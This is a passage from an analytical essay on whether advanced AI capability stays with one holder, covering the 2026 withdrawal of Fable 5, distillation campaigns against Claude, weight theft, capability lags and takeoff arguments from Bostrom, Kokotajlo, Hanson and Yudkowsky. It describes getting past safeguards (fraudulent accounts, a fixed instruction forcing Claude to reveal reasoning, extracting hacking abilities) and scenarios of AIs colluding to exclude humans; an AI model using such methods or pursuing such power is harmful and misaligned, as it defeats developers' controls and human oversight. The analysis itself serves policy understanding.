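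Anthropic did not expect withholding the model to work for long either. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that the company thought models with similar cyber abilities could become more common within six to twelve months.

### Use inside the company before release

A developer can benefit from private use for a while and still sell access later, because its staff can work with a model before anyone else gets it. Companies rarely publish when internal use starts, so the evidence is patchy. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its staff had spent "the past few weeks" using the model to find security flaws, and some partners had also used it for several weeks. The public got Fable 5 nine weeks after that announcement.

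Developers do not sell every model they build. *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, reports that an internal research model OpenAI did not intend to release played the main role in the July attack on Hugging Face. Counting only the models on sale therefore underestimates what developers have, though a research model is not necessarily better than those on sale.

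Government policy may lengthen the gap between when a developer can use a new model and when its customers can. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary 30-day review of the most advanced models before release, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens*. A developer that takes part can presumably keep using its model in-house during the review.

The value of a head start depends on how much the model speeds up the developer's own work. Digital Trends reports Google's claim that Argon increased the amount of code its AI agents submitted internally by more than 35 percent, while nearly a third fewer changes had to be undone. If Google's research as a whole had gone 35 percent faster, which is a much stronger claim, two weeks of exclusive use would have gained it about five days, and six months about nine weeks. With delays as short as those in 2026, private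 use before release looks like a modest benefit for companies that mean to sell. If the model sped up research several times over, private use would be worth far more, and a developer would have a strong reason to delay release longer.

### What a customer can lose overnight

Most buyers in 2026 rented the use of a model on computers that the developer or a cloud company ran.

Customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after its release. At 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every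 minute. He got a reply just before 9.58 pm and, a minute later, an error message with an instruction to use an older Anthropic model.

IBTimes UK traces the order to Amazon, whose chief executive had told officials that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic considered this a narrow way around its safeguards and disagreed that it justified a recall. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In either account, customers had no part in the dispute. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

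UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that the models returned with new safeguards and different terms of access. It also reports that cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft would get them back later, so the shutdown also affected customers who used the models through those companies.

Anthropic then decided, without any government order, that subscribers would have to pay separately for Fable 5 from 8 July. After complaints, it postponed the change until 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Willison writes that by 18 July subscribers no longer had to worry about losing the model, though those on the 20-dollar plan did not have it. Anthropic's customers had seen a model withdrawn, altered and repriced in under six weeks.

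If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order would have come too late. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware could have kept using Fable 5, in any country, for as long as they liked. Criminals could have done so too, and nobody could have added a safeguard to their copies. A licence can forbid certain uses of published weights, but the publisher can't block those uses on other people's computers, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing.

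This kind of independence also weakens as the model becomes outdated. Someone who has the weights of a 2026 model still has only that model in 2028, and must wait for another developer to publish a newer one or learn to train a successor. They are still independent in the meantime, because the original developer can't stop them from using the model they have.

Critch and Krueger's third route therefore supports the multiplicity thesis less than one might expect from the sales figures. The incentive to duplicate and sell systems is as strong as they said, but the leading American companies have mostly responded by running the copies themselves and selling access. They have not sold or published the weights of their strongest models, so each of those models has many users but only one controller. Selling access may still help rivals indirectly, because they can train their own models on the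 outputs.

### How Europe came to build its own satellites

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an example of a service that one country offers to everybody while keeping control of it. The US military built GPS for its own use. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, President Reagan promised to let civil aircraft use the system free of charge once it was ready. For years the military deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, and civilian receivers immediately became roughly ten times more accurate.

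Drivers, farmers and airlines all over the world came to depend on GPS but had no say in how the United States ran it. In 1999 the European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo, partly so that Europe would not depend on satellites under another country's military control.

Private companies were supposed to pay for much of Galileo, but the arrangement collapsed in 2007. Investors had good reason to hesitate, since it is hard to charge for a service the United States provides free through GPS. The European Union paid for Galileo with public money, and it began to offer services in December 2016, seventeen years after the proposal. China completed its global system, BeiDou, in 2020.

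Free access thus weakened the commercial reason to build an alternative but strengthened the political one. Cheap AI could have a similar effect. A company that can rent an excellent model has little reason to train its own, but a government has more reason to do so if its hospitals and ministries come to rely on a foreign model.

AI customers are more vulnerable to being cut off than GPS users were. GPS satellites broadcast one signal to everyone below, and receivers send nothing back, so the United States can't refuse service to a particular driver. An AI developer receives each request separately, so it can refuse one customer, or one kind of question, while still serving everyone else.

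Europe was also able to take seventeen years because GPS kept working in the meantime and the United States did not use it to stop Galileo. A government that depended on a far more powerful AI might not have that long.

Am.ee reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said the June shutdown had affected customers in Britain. He also raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's investment of 1.1 billion pounds in AI chips. The chips would let Britain run a powerful model at home, but the country would still have to train one or get the weights from somebody else.

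## How rivals copy a capability and how long it takes

Someone who wants their own powerful system, not just permission to use one, can develop an equivalent. They can also work from published methods and hire people who know the unpublished ones, train a model on a rival's outputs, steal the weights, or download weights that a developer has published. These routes differ in cost and in how much the new holder depends on the original holder afterwards.

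### Building an equivalent

Parallel development is the most demanding route for a rival, which needs its own researchers, data and chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. A rival that succeeds gets a system nobody can withdraw and learns how to make the next one.

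A close competitor can be well on its way to a capability before the leader announces it. Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the UK AI Security Institute uses as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same test within weeks. Training a large model from scratch takes longer than that, so OpenAI must already have been close. One test can't show that the two models were equal in everything, but the result suggests that withholding a model won't stop a close competitor from matching it.

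Rivals further behind gain something just from knowing that a thing can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI showed with its o1 model that a system does much better at mathematics and programming if it reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and didn't explain how to train it. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later and published its method. (OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek had help from OpenAI's own models.)

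Published methods cost almost nothing to obtain. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. All eight researchers eventually left Google, though one later returned.

People who leave a laboratory also know what its papers omit, including what didn't work. Suppose a laboratory has twenty promising ideas, each costs 10 million dollars to test, and only one works. A rival testing them in random order needs 10.5 tests on average. If it hires someone who knows which idea works, it needs only one test and saves 95 million dollars on average. But the rival must still pay for the chips and the training run, because papers and recruits supply only knowledge.

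### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the 2015 paper that gave the method its name, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. A rival usually sees only the text the teacher produces, so it uses a simpler objective. For each prompt x and teacher's answer y, training adjusts the student to reduce the average of

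−ln q(y | x),

where q(y | x) is the probability that the student would give the same answer. If the student gives the teacher's answer a probability of 1 percent, the penalty is 4.6. At 50 percent it is 0.69. With enough examples, the average penalty is lowest when the student gives every answer exactly as often as the teacher does.

Training a model to imitate another takes longer when a rival can see only the other model's text. Suppose the model being copied would continue a sentence with one word 70 percent of the time, another 20 percent and a third 10 percent. Its owner can read all three numbers at once, but an outsider has to repeat the same prompt many times to estimate them.

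The objective also covers only the prompts somebody gave the teacher. Much can transfer when those prompts suit the purpose. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reports training a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. That model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek had the same small model learn by trial and error instead. A student can therefore learn from a teacher a way of reasoning that it would struggle to discover by itself.

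Other abilities transfer badly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style. They often got facts wrong, and they improved little or not at all on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

The rival also doesn't get the teacher's weights or training software, and it gets the teacher's refusals only if the data includes examples of them. Imitation alone also limits accuracy, because a perfect copy of a teacher that is right 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent. A rival can exceed that limit when it can check answers and keep only the correct ones, for example by running programs to see which ones work.

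A rival can also use the teacher model for more than answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four uses: the teacher can write new training material, reveal its reasoning, remove errors from existing data, or grade the student's work. When the teacher grades, the student tries its own solutions and learns from the marks, so it may surpass the teacher wherever judging an answer is easier than finding one. The IAPS memo cautions that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That limit is more plausible when the student copies answers than when the teacher grades its attempts.

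### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges to them, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

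Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced each one Anthropic closed. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade work against a marking scheme. MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at programming and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

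OpenAI had made a similar accusation earlier that month in a memo to a US House committee. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had used disguised third-party services to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Google reported a single campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to extract its model's reasoning, but didn't name the companies involved.

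The accused companies mostly said nothing. Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that CNN had asked all three about Anthropic's claims, and that DeepSeek had not yet commented publicly on OpenAI's. CyberScoop could not immediately reach the companies for its article *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude's capabilities*.

The accusations grew over the summer, and in July the Trump administration said Moonshot had illegally used Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Kimi K3. China replied that its AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026)). Several researchers sided with Moonshot because of a lack of evidence, and some also pointed to technical innovations in the model, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast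 US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of siphoning capabilities from American models and said the Chinese government probably knew. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation.

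Two days later Anthropic published much larger numbers and named seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports over 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba between May and July, peaking at almost 3 million a day. Every request contained a fixed instruction that made Claude reveal its reasoning, which Alibaba allegedly used to train its Qwen models. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

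Some of that traffic came from the companies' own customers. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers the answers as though Kimi had written them. If so, the number of exchanges doesn't reliably measure how much training data Moonshot collected, because some of them served customers. Anthropic can count requests, but it mostly has to infer what the companies did with the answers.

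China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations baseless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models (National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*). Moonshot declined to comment (The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*), and Alibaba did not immediately respond (Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026)). The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, but that doesn't address the claim about fraudulent accounts.

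### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted. It has an interest in saying so because it competes with them and argues that restrictions on chip sales are working. CNAS also considers distillation important, but admits that nobody outside the companies can measure its effect. Outside researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. They don't have the starting model or the data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

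CNAS bases its argument partly on the volume of data. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that, even divided among three companies, this would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch thinks DeepSeek used in one stage of training R1.

The comparison doesn't work for DeepSeek, which made less than 1 percent of the exchanges. If those were of average length, DeepSeek got between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, far less than MiniMax and also less than the 6.4 billion in the comparison dataset. An equal third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the size of that dataset.

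CNAS also argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for well-run companies to spend so much effort on something that wasn't worthwhile. Whether it would be an error depends on how much they spent. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) puts Fable's price at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 400 billion tokens would cost $20 million, and the companies probably paid much less. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could sensibly pay that much for modest help.

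The September figures are harder to dismiss as a cheap experiment. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed the earlier ones were, they would total 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion.

CNAS notes that Chinese models come close to American ones on programming tests but trail on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, because programming skills may be easier to extract. Companies with few chips could also produce it by concentrating on work that customers pay for. The test results don't show which explanation is right.

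In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman consider distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, a serious enough threat to warrant sanctions, but they call the amount of capability transferred "unclear and disputed". Distillation doesn't always improve a model, and they say that Chinese companies also make genuine advances of their own. One reader complained that the article treats distillation as an existential threat to the industry while admitting that its effect is unknown. The complaint is fair, though a country might still reasonably take precautions against a threat it can't measure.

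Distillation probably explains part of why the followers can advance so cheaply, but much less of how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep up with one another. A rival also can't distil a system it can't query, so restricting access helps protect the first holder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company found only one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos models. Infobae reports that Zhipu, another of the accused companies, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences too strong and turned to an older model.

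### Stolen weights and published ones

A thief who got the weights would have the whole system at once, without training anything. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. But the thief would be left with an ageing model unless they could train a successor, and without enough chips they could serve only a few users.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers from stealing its model weights, but not states with programmes that specifically target the company. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2024 that no AI developer could yet protect its weights from the most capable states, and that developing such protection might take five years. CNAS says American developers have since invested heavily in protecting their weights, but that distillation gets around this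 protection because it doesn't require access to the weights.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can legally download what a thief would have had to steal, though running the largest models takes a server with several expensive AI chips. Thousands of groups, from universities to criminals, can then have their own independent copies. Limiting a release to a few people can also be hard. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

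Open release also makes the other routes easier. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model and published the resulting model, other developers can freely distil from it. They don't need fraudulent accounts, and the American company can't detect them.

### The measured lags

Capability lag is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. Its length depends on who is following whom and on what researchers test.

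Epoch estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. It scored models on a single scale built from many tests, then compared the date when any model first reached a given score with the date when an open-weight model did. This lag is the most useful figure for estimating when a capability will become available to everyone.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a somewhat longer lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. It runs its own tests, so developers have less opportunity to train for them than for public ones, which may explain some of the difference. The lag in one field can also differ from the lag in general ability.

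Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security, though the gap changed over that period. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison overlaps with the one between open and closed models.

The order changes faster at the top. By Epoch's count, the median leader on its capability index was overtaken after about seven weeks. A change of leader shows that developers are close in capability only if the new leader comes from a different company, as happened in 2026, when the top places passed between OpenAI and Anthropic. By contrast, no other company had a clearly better model than OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a year after its release in March 2023.

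These figures mostly compare release dates, which can understate a developer's lead. Suppose a developer uses a system in-house for three months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equally capable one four months after that release. The measured lag is four months, but the first developer had the capability to itself for seven months if the rival released its system as soon as it was ready. The lag really was four months if the rival also used its system in-house for three months first.

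### A catch-up calculation

Better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, so a poorer rival can eventually afford what only the leader could afford at first. Suppose the leader used an amount C, and the amount required falls by a factor of e each year. (Here e stands for that yearly factor, not the mathematical constant.) After t years, the requirement is C/eᵗ. A rival with a fraction f of the leader's computing can match the original system once C/eᵗ has fallen to fC, which gives

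t = ln(1/f) / ln(e).

| Yearly fall in the computing required | Rival with half the leader's computing | Rival with a tenth | Rival with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 0.4 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 0.2 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They examined language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, with a plausible range of about 1.8 to 5.3.

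The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues. The paper introduced the method behind Epoch's capability index, which measures how well models do on tests. Aaron Scher suggested the sixtyfold rate in a 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He looked at how quickly the least compute used to train a model of a given capability had fallen.

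The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Training a model to reason at length can make it much better at mathematics while barely helping it predict the next word of an encyclopaedia article, so a measure based on text prediction misses most of the gain.

Some recent models that took little computing to train may also have been distilled from models that took far more. If a developer uses 1,000 units of computing to train a teacher, and a rival distils it into an equally capable student with 10, the student's training appears to need a hundred times less computing, but it depended on the original 1,000. The rival gets that saving only with access to the teacher, so a lower rate of efficiency improvement seems more appropriate when the first holder lets nobody else use the system. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing would take about a year and a half longer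 to match that system at the threefold rate than at the sixtyfold rate.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured improvement in algorithms came from methods that save the most computing power in very large training runs. If so, a rival with small training runs would benefit less than the average rate of improvement suggests, and would catch up more slowly.

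The Chinese lag allows a rough check of the formula. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security put 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing in the United States and 14 percent in China. If those shares roughly reflect what single developers in each country can use, f is about 0.19. The expected lag is 18 months if the yearly fall is threefold, 11 months if it is sixfold and 5 months if it is sixtyfold. A seven-month lag corresponds to a yearly fall of about 17-fold.

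Distillation may not account for all of the difference between 18 months and 7, because the rival's own computing grows too. If it grows g-fold a year, ln(e) in the formula becomes ln(e) + ln(g). With fourfold growth, roughly the pace at which the computing behind leading models has increased, even the threefold rate gives a lag of eight months. With twofold growth, it gives 11. Chinese developers' computing may have grown more slowly because of restrictions on chip sales, or faster because of smuggled chips and foreign data centres. It is therefore impossible to tell from the length of the lag how much distillation helped them.

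The formula also assumes that the rival learns about better methods as soon as the leader does. If the leader keeps its improvements secret, the rival has to find its own, so the requirement falls more slowly for the rival than for the leader. t is also only the time the rival needs to match the system the leader had at the start. By then the leader will have a better one, which matters more if AI speeds up research.

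### When copying takes longer

Test scores may make followers look closer to the leader than they are. A developer that is behind knows which public tests people will use to judge it and can train for them. Suppose two models both score 70 percent on a well-known test, but on new problems the leader scores 70 and the follower 55. If the follower's score on new problems rises by 3 points a month, it is five months behind, even though the public test shows no lag. Human raters similarly overrated the models trained on ChatGPT's answers.

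Even if lags are short, few organisations may be able to follow. CNAS cites a projection by Epoch that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. If only five companies can afford that, parallel development leads to at most five holders, however quickly they match one another. Everyone else depends on somebody continuing to publish model weights. Five holders would still satisfy the multiplicity thesis, which requires only more than one.

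Some technologies have stayed with a single maker for years although rivals wanted them. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine makes the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second, then directs it with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers didn't use the technology in commercial chips until about 2019. Two experienced Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, worked on it and gave up.

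Export controls prevent China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it has tried to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if China met the government's target, it would be about nine years behind the first commercial chips made with EUV.

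Hiring people who know the secrets evidently helps with such machines too, but their knowledge isn't enough. The Shenzhen team also needs mirrors and lasers that only a few suppliers can make, and it will need a new set for every machine it builds. A copied AI model needs no such parts, and the same weights can run on any suitable chips. AI models therefore look much easier to copy than ASML's machines, at least while followers can buy, rent or smuggle the chips. The makers of the best AI chips rely on ASML, so a country could match the leading model within months and still be years away from making the chips to run it.

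## Whether the first holder's lead could grow faster than rivals catch up

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could become a large lead in capability before anyone copies the system. A rival that is four months behind today may still be four months behind next year but much further behind in capability, because the leader could achieve far more in those four months. This is the hardest of the theoretical objections to the multiplicity thesis to answer.

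If capability multiplies by g each year and the follower reaches every stage t years after the leader, the leader is gᵗ times as capable as the follower. At g = 8, a lag of four months (a third of a year) makes the leader twice as capable. At g = 1,000, the same lag makes it ten times as capable.

| Yearly growth in capability | Two months' lag | Four months' lag | Seven months' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
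| 8-fold | 1.4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 100-fold | 2.2 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.2 | 10 | 56 |

Capability has to be measured by a quantity that can multiply, such as the amount of computing needed to produce an equally good model with today's methods. If the computing behind leading models grows fourfold a year and better methods make it go three times as far each year, the yearly growth factor g is 12. A leader four months ahead then has about 2.3 times its rivals' capability. The objection holds only if g becomes much larger than 12.

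The lead also grows only if the lag stays roughly as long as it is now. If everyone's research goes ten times as fast, the yearly growth factor g becomes g¹⁰, but the lag falls from t to t/10, so the gap is still gᵗ. Raising g from 8 to 1,000 takes a speed-up of about 3.3 times. If that also cuts a four-month lag to 1.2 months, the leader is still only twice as capable as its rival. But if three of the four months are spent on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for chips to arrive, the lag falls only to 3.3 months and the leader becomes almost seven times as capable.

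### Bostrom's comparison of lead and takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". He compares the length of a project's lead with the length of the takeoff, his term for AI's rise from human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second has begun. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If its length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

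To see how long leads usually last, Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The second country followed the first within one to four months in three cases and after about three to five years in the other three. Spying and published information often helped the second country. Bostrom also mentions public-key cryptography, which may be a closer parallel to AI because it needed no factories. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics worked them out independently in 1976 and 1978.

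Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in capability. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Each project's AI needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world together, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

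The book also contains a simple growth model that shows how this could happen. An AI's capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. After that, the AI's own contribution grows with its capability, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability has grown a thousandfold just under 18 months after the crossover. If a follower stays four months behind on the same path, the leader is 1.2 times as capable as the follower at the leader's crossover, 5.4 times as capable 17 months later, and about 170 times as capable less than a month after that.

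Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. Taken literally, it makes capability infinite in month 18, but real growth would run into physical limits first. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on the chapter, pointed out that before the crossover most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the growth model, too, almost all of the gap opens in the last few months.

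Copying could also get harder as the gap widens. Bostrom expects imitation to limit a leader's advantage, but says a follower too far behind may be unable to use what it learns, for instance if the leader's new methods only work on a kind of system the follower lacks. A laboratory whose AI does the research also has fewer employees for rivals to hire. If it stops selling access to its AI, rivals can't use the outputs to train their own models and have to rely on their own research or on theft.

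### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could pull ahead even without a sudden takeoff. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress is 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, about four months should be.

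Kokotajlo argued that a single project could extend its lead without out-researching the rest of the world combined, which many people had told him was impossible. A project that keeps its own discoveries secret can still use everything that others publish, so it has more to work with than any single rival. It would have to go without sales for a few years, but when he wrote, the AI laboratory DeepMind had never made a profit, and its parent company kept funding it.

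Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A leader with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead of rivals that find 100 new ones a year. If AI lets the rivals find 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead.

Kokotajlo compares two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. AI projects would follow this pattern if each kept all its discoveries to itself. If instead the leader gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, its rivals benefit from that research too, and its lead in time shrinks sharply. He still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff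 lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The leading American companies now publish little about how they train their best models, so rivals get less help from published research than they did when Google published the transformer. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were about level in November 2026. Either they are finding the same ideas separately or the ideas are leaking, and secrecy hasn't yet given either company a growing lead, measured in time.

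### Hanson and Yudkowsky on trading improvements

Much of the dispute collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* was also about whether improvements would stay private. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom".

Hanson expected AI projects to trade, and thought AIs might buy and sell parts of minds much as a computer maker buys memory chips. A project that bought the best parts would do better than one that made everything itself, and the maker of a good part would have a reason to sell it. He was also sympathetic to the idea that the main reason AIs learned slowly was that they knew so little. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes his interest in Cyc, a project whose staff entered millions of facts about the world by hand. If that kind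 of knowledge matters most, one clever insight won't put a project ahead of everyone else, because gathering the knowledge takes a lot of work.

In *True Sources of Disagreement* and other posts, Yudkowsky objected that Hanson treated AIs like people who were cheaper to produce, with fixed designs. He asked what would happen once somebody changed the design, since an AI could run on far more hardware and rewrite its own software. He pointed out that humans have only about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, while an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much computing power. He also doubted that parts made for one AI would be much use in another with a different design, whereas an AI that improved itself could use the improvement at once.

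Hanson answered that extra hardware and better software were also parts that projects could buy and sell. He said that he and Yudkowsky had been debating this very question of how easily AIs could improve those parts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky later identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further an AI improves by using its gains to improve itself.

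Small differences in those returns have a large effect on the total improvement. Suppose an AI first becomes 10 percent better, and each improvement leads to another that is r times as large. If r = 0.5, the improvements add up to 20 percent. If r = 0.9, they add up to 100 percent. If r is 1 or more, they continue until something else limits them.

Later developments have favored Hanson's view of how improvements spread. Companies don't trade parts of their models, and a piece cut out of Claude would be useless inside one of OpenAI's, but nearly all leading language models are transformers, so a training method that works for one developer will often work for another. Hanson's view of hand-coded knowledge has held up less well, since today's models learn from enormous amounts of text instead. Yudkowsky gave a rough argument, which he called "pretty naive", that an AI able to improve itself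 at all would probably take off in less than a week or more than a century. AI has so far improved over months and years, though he could reply that the process he had in mind hasn't started.

In the debate, Yudkowsky feared even an outcome in which trade let many AIs improve together, because they could agree among themselves to cut humans out of the legal system. That would leave many systems and no human principals, which isn't what Critch and Krueger meant by multiplicity.

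### From a better model to power over rivals

A leader whose system is ten times as capable on some scale isn't necessarily ten times as powerful. A model that took ten times the computing power to train may score 85 percent on a test where its rival scores 80. Even if the extra ability is real and useful, the leader has to turn it into money, weapons, political support or control of other people's computers before it can dominate anyone.

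Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave rough numbers for this in the discussion that Grace hosted. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive just to reach a modest share of the world's output. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let the company steal theirs.

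The multiple has fallen a lot since 2014 because the companies have grown. The world's armed forces spent about 2.7 trillion dollars in 2024. A company that takes in 70 billion dollars a year, the figure Axios reported for OpenAI, would match that if it became about 39 times as productive. Another participant objected that a project needn't outproduce the world, since it might be enough to overpower the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere, which are only a small part of the economy.

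But productive companies don't own armies, and building one takes time. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that AI and robots will raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, so that within a decade at most the leader's economy would dwarf the others. The leader could then produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If one economy grows by 30 percent a year and another by 3 percent, the first grows about tenfold relative to the second in ten years. But if the second starts growing just as fast four months after the first, the first gains only about 8 percent on it, which isn't enough to conquer anybody.

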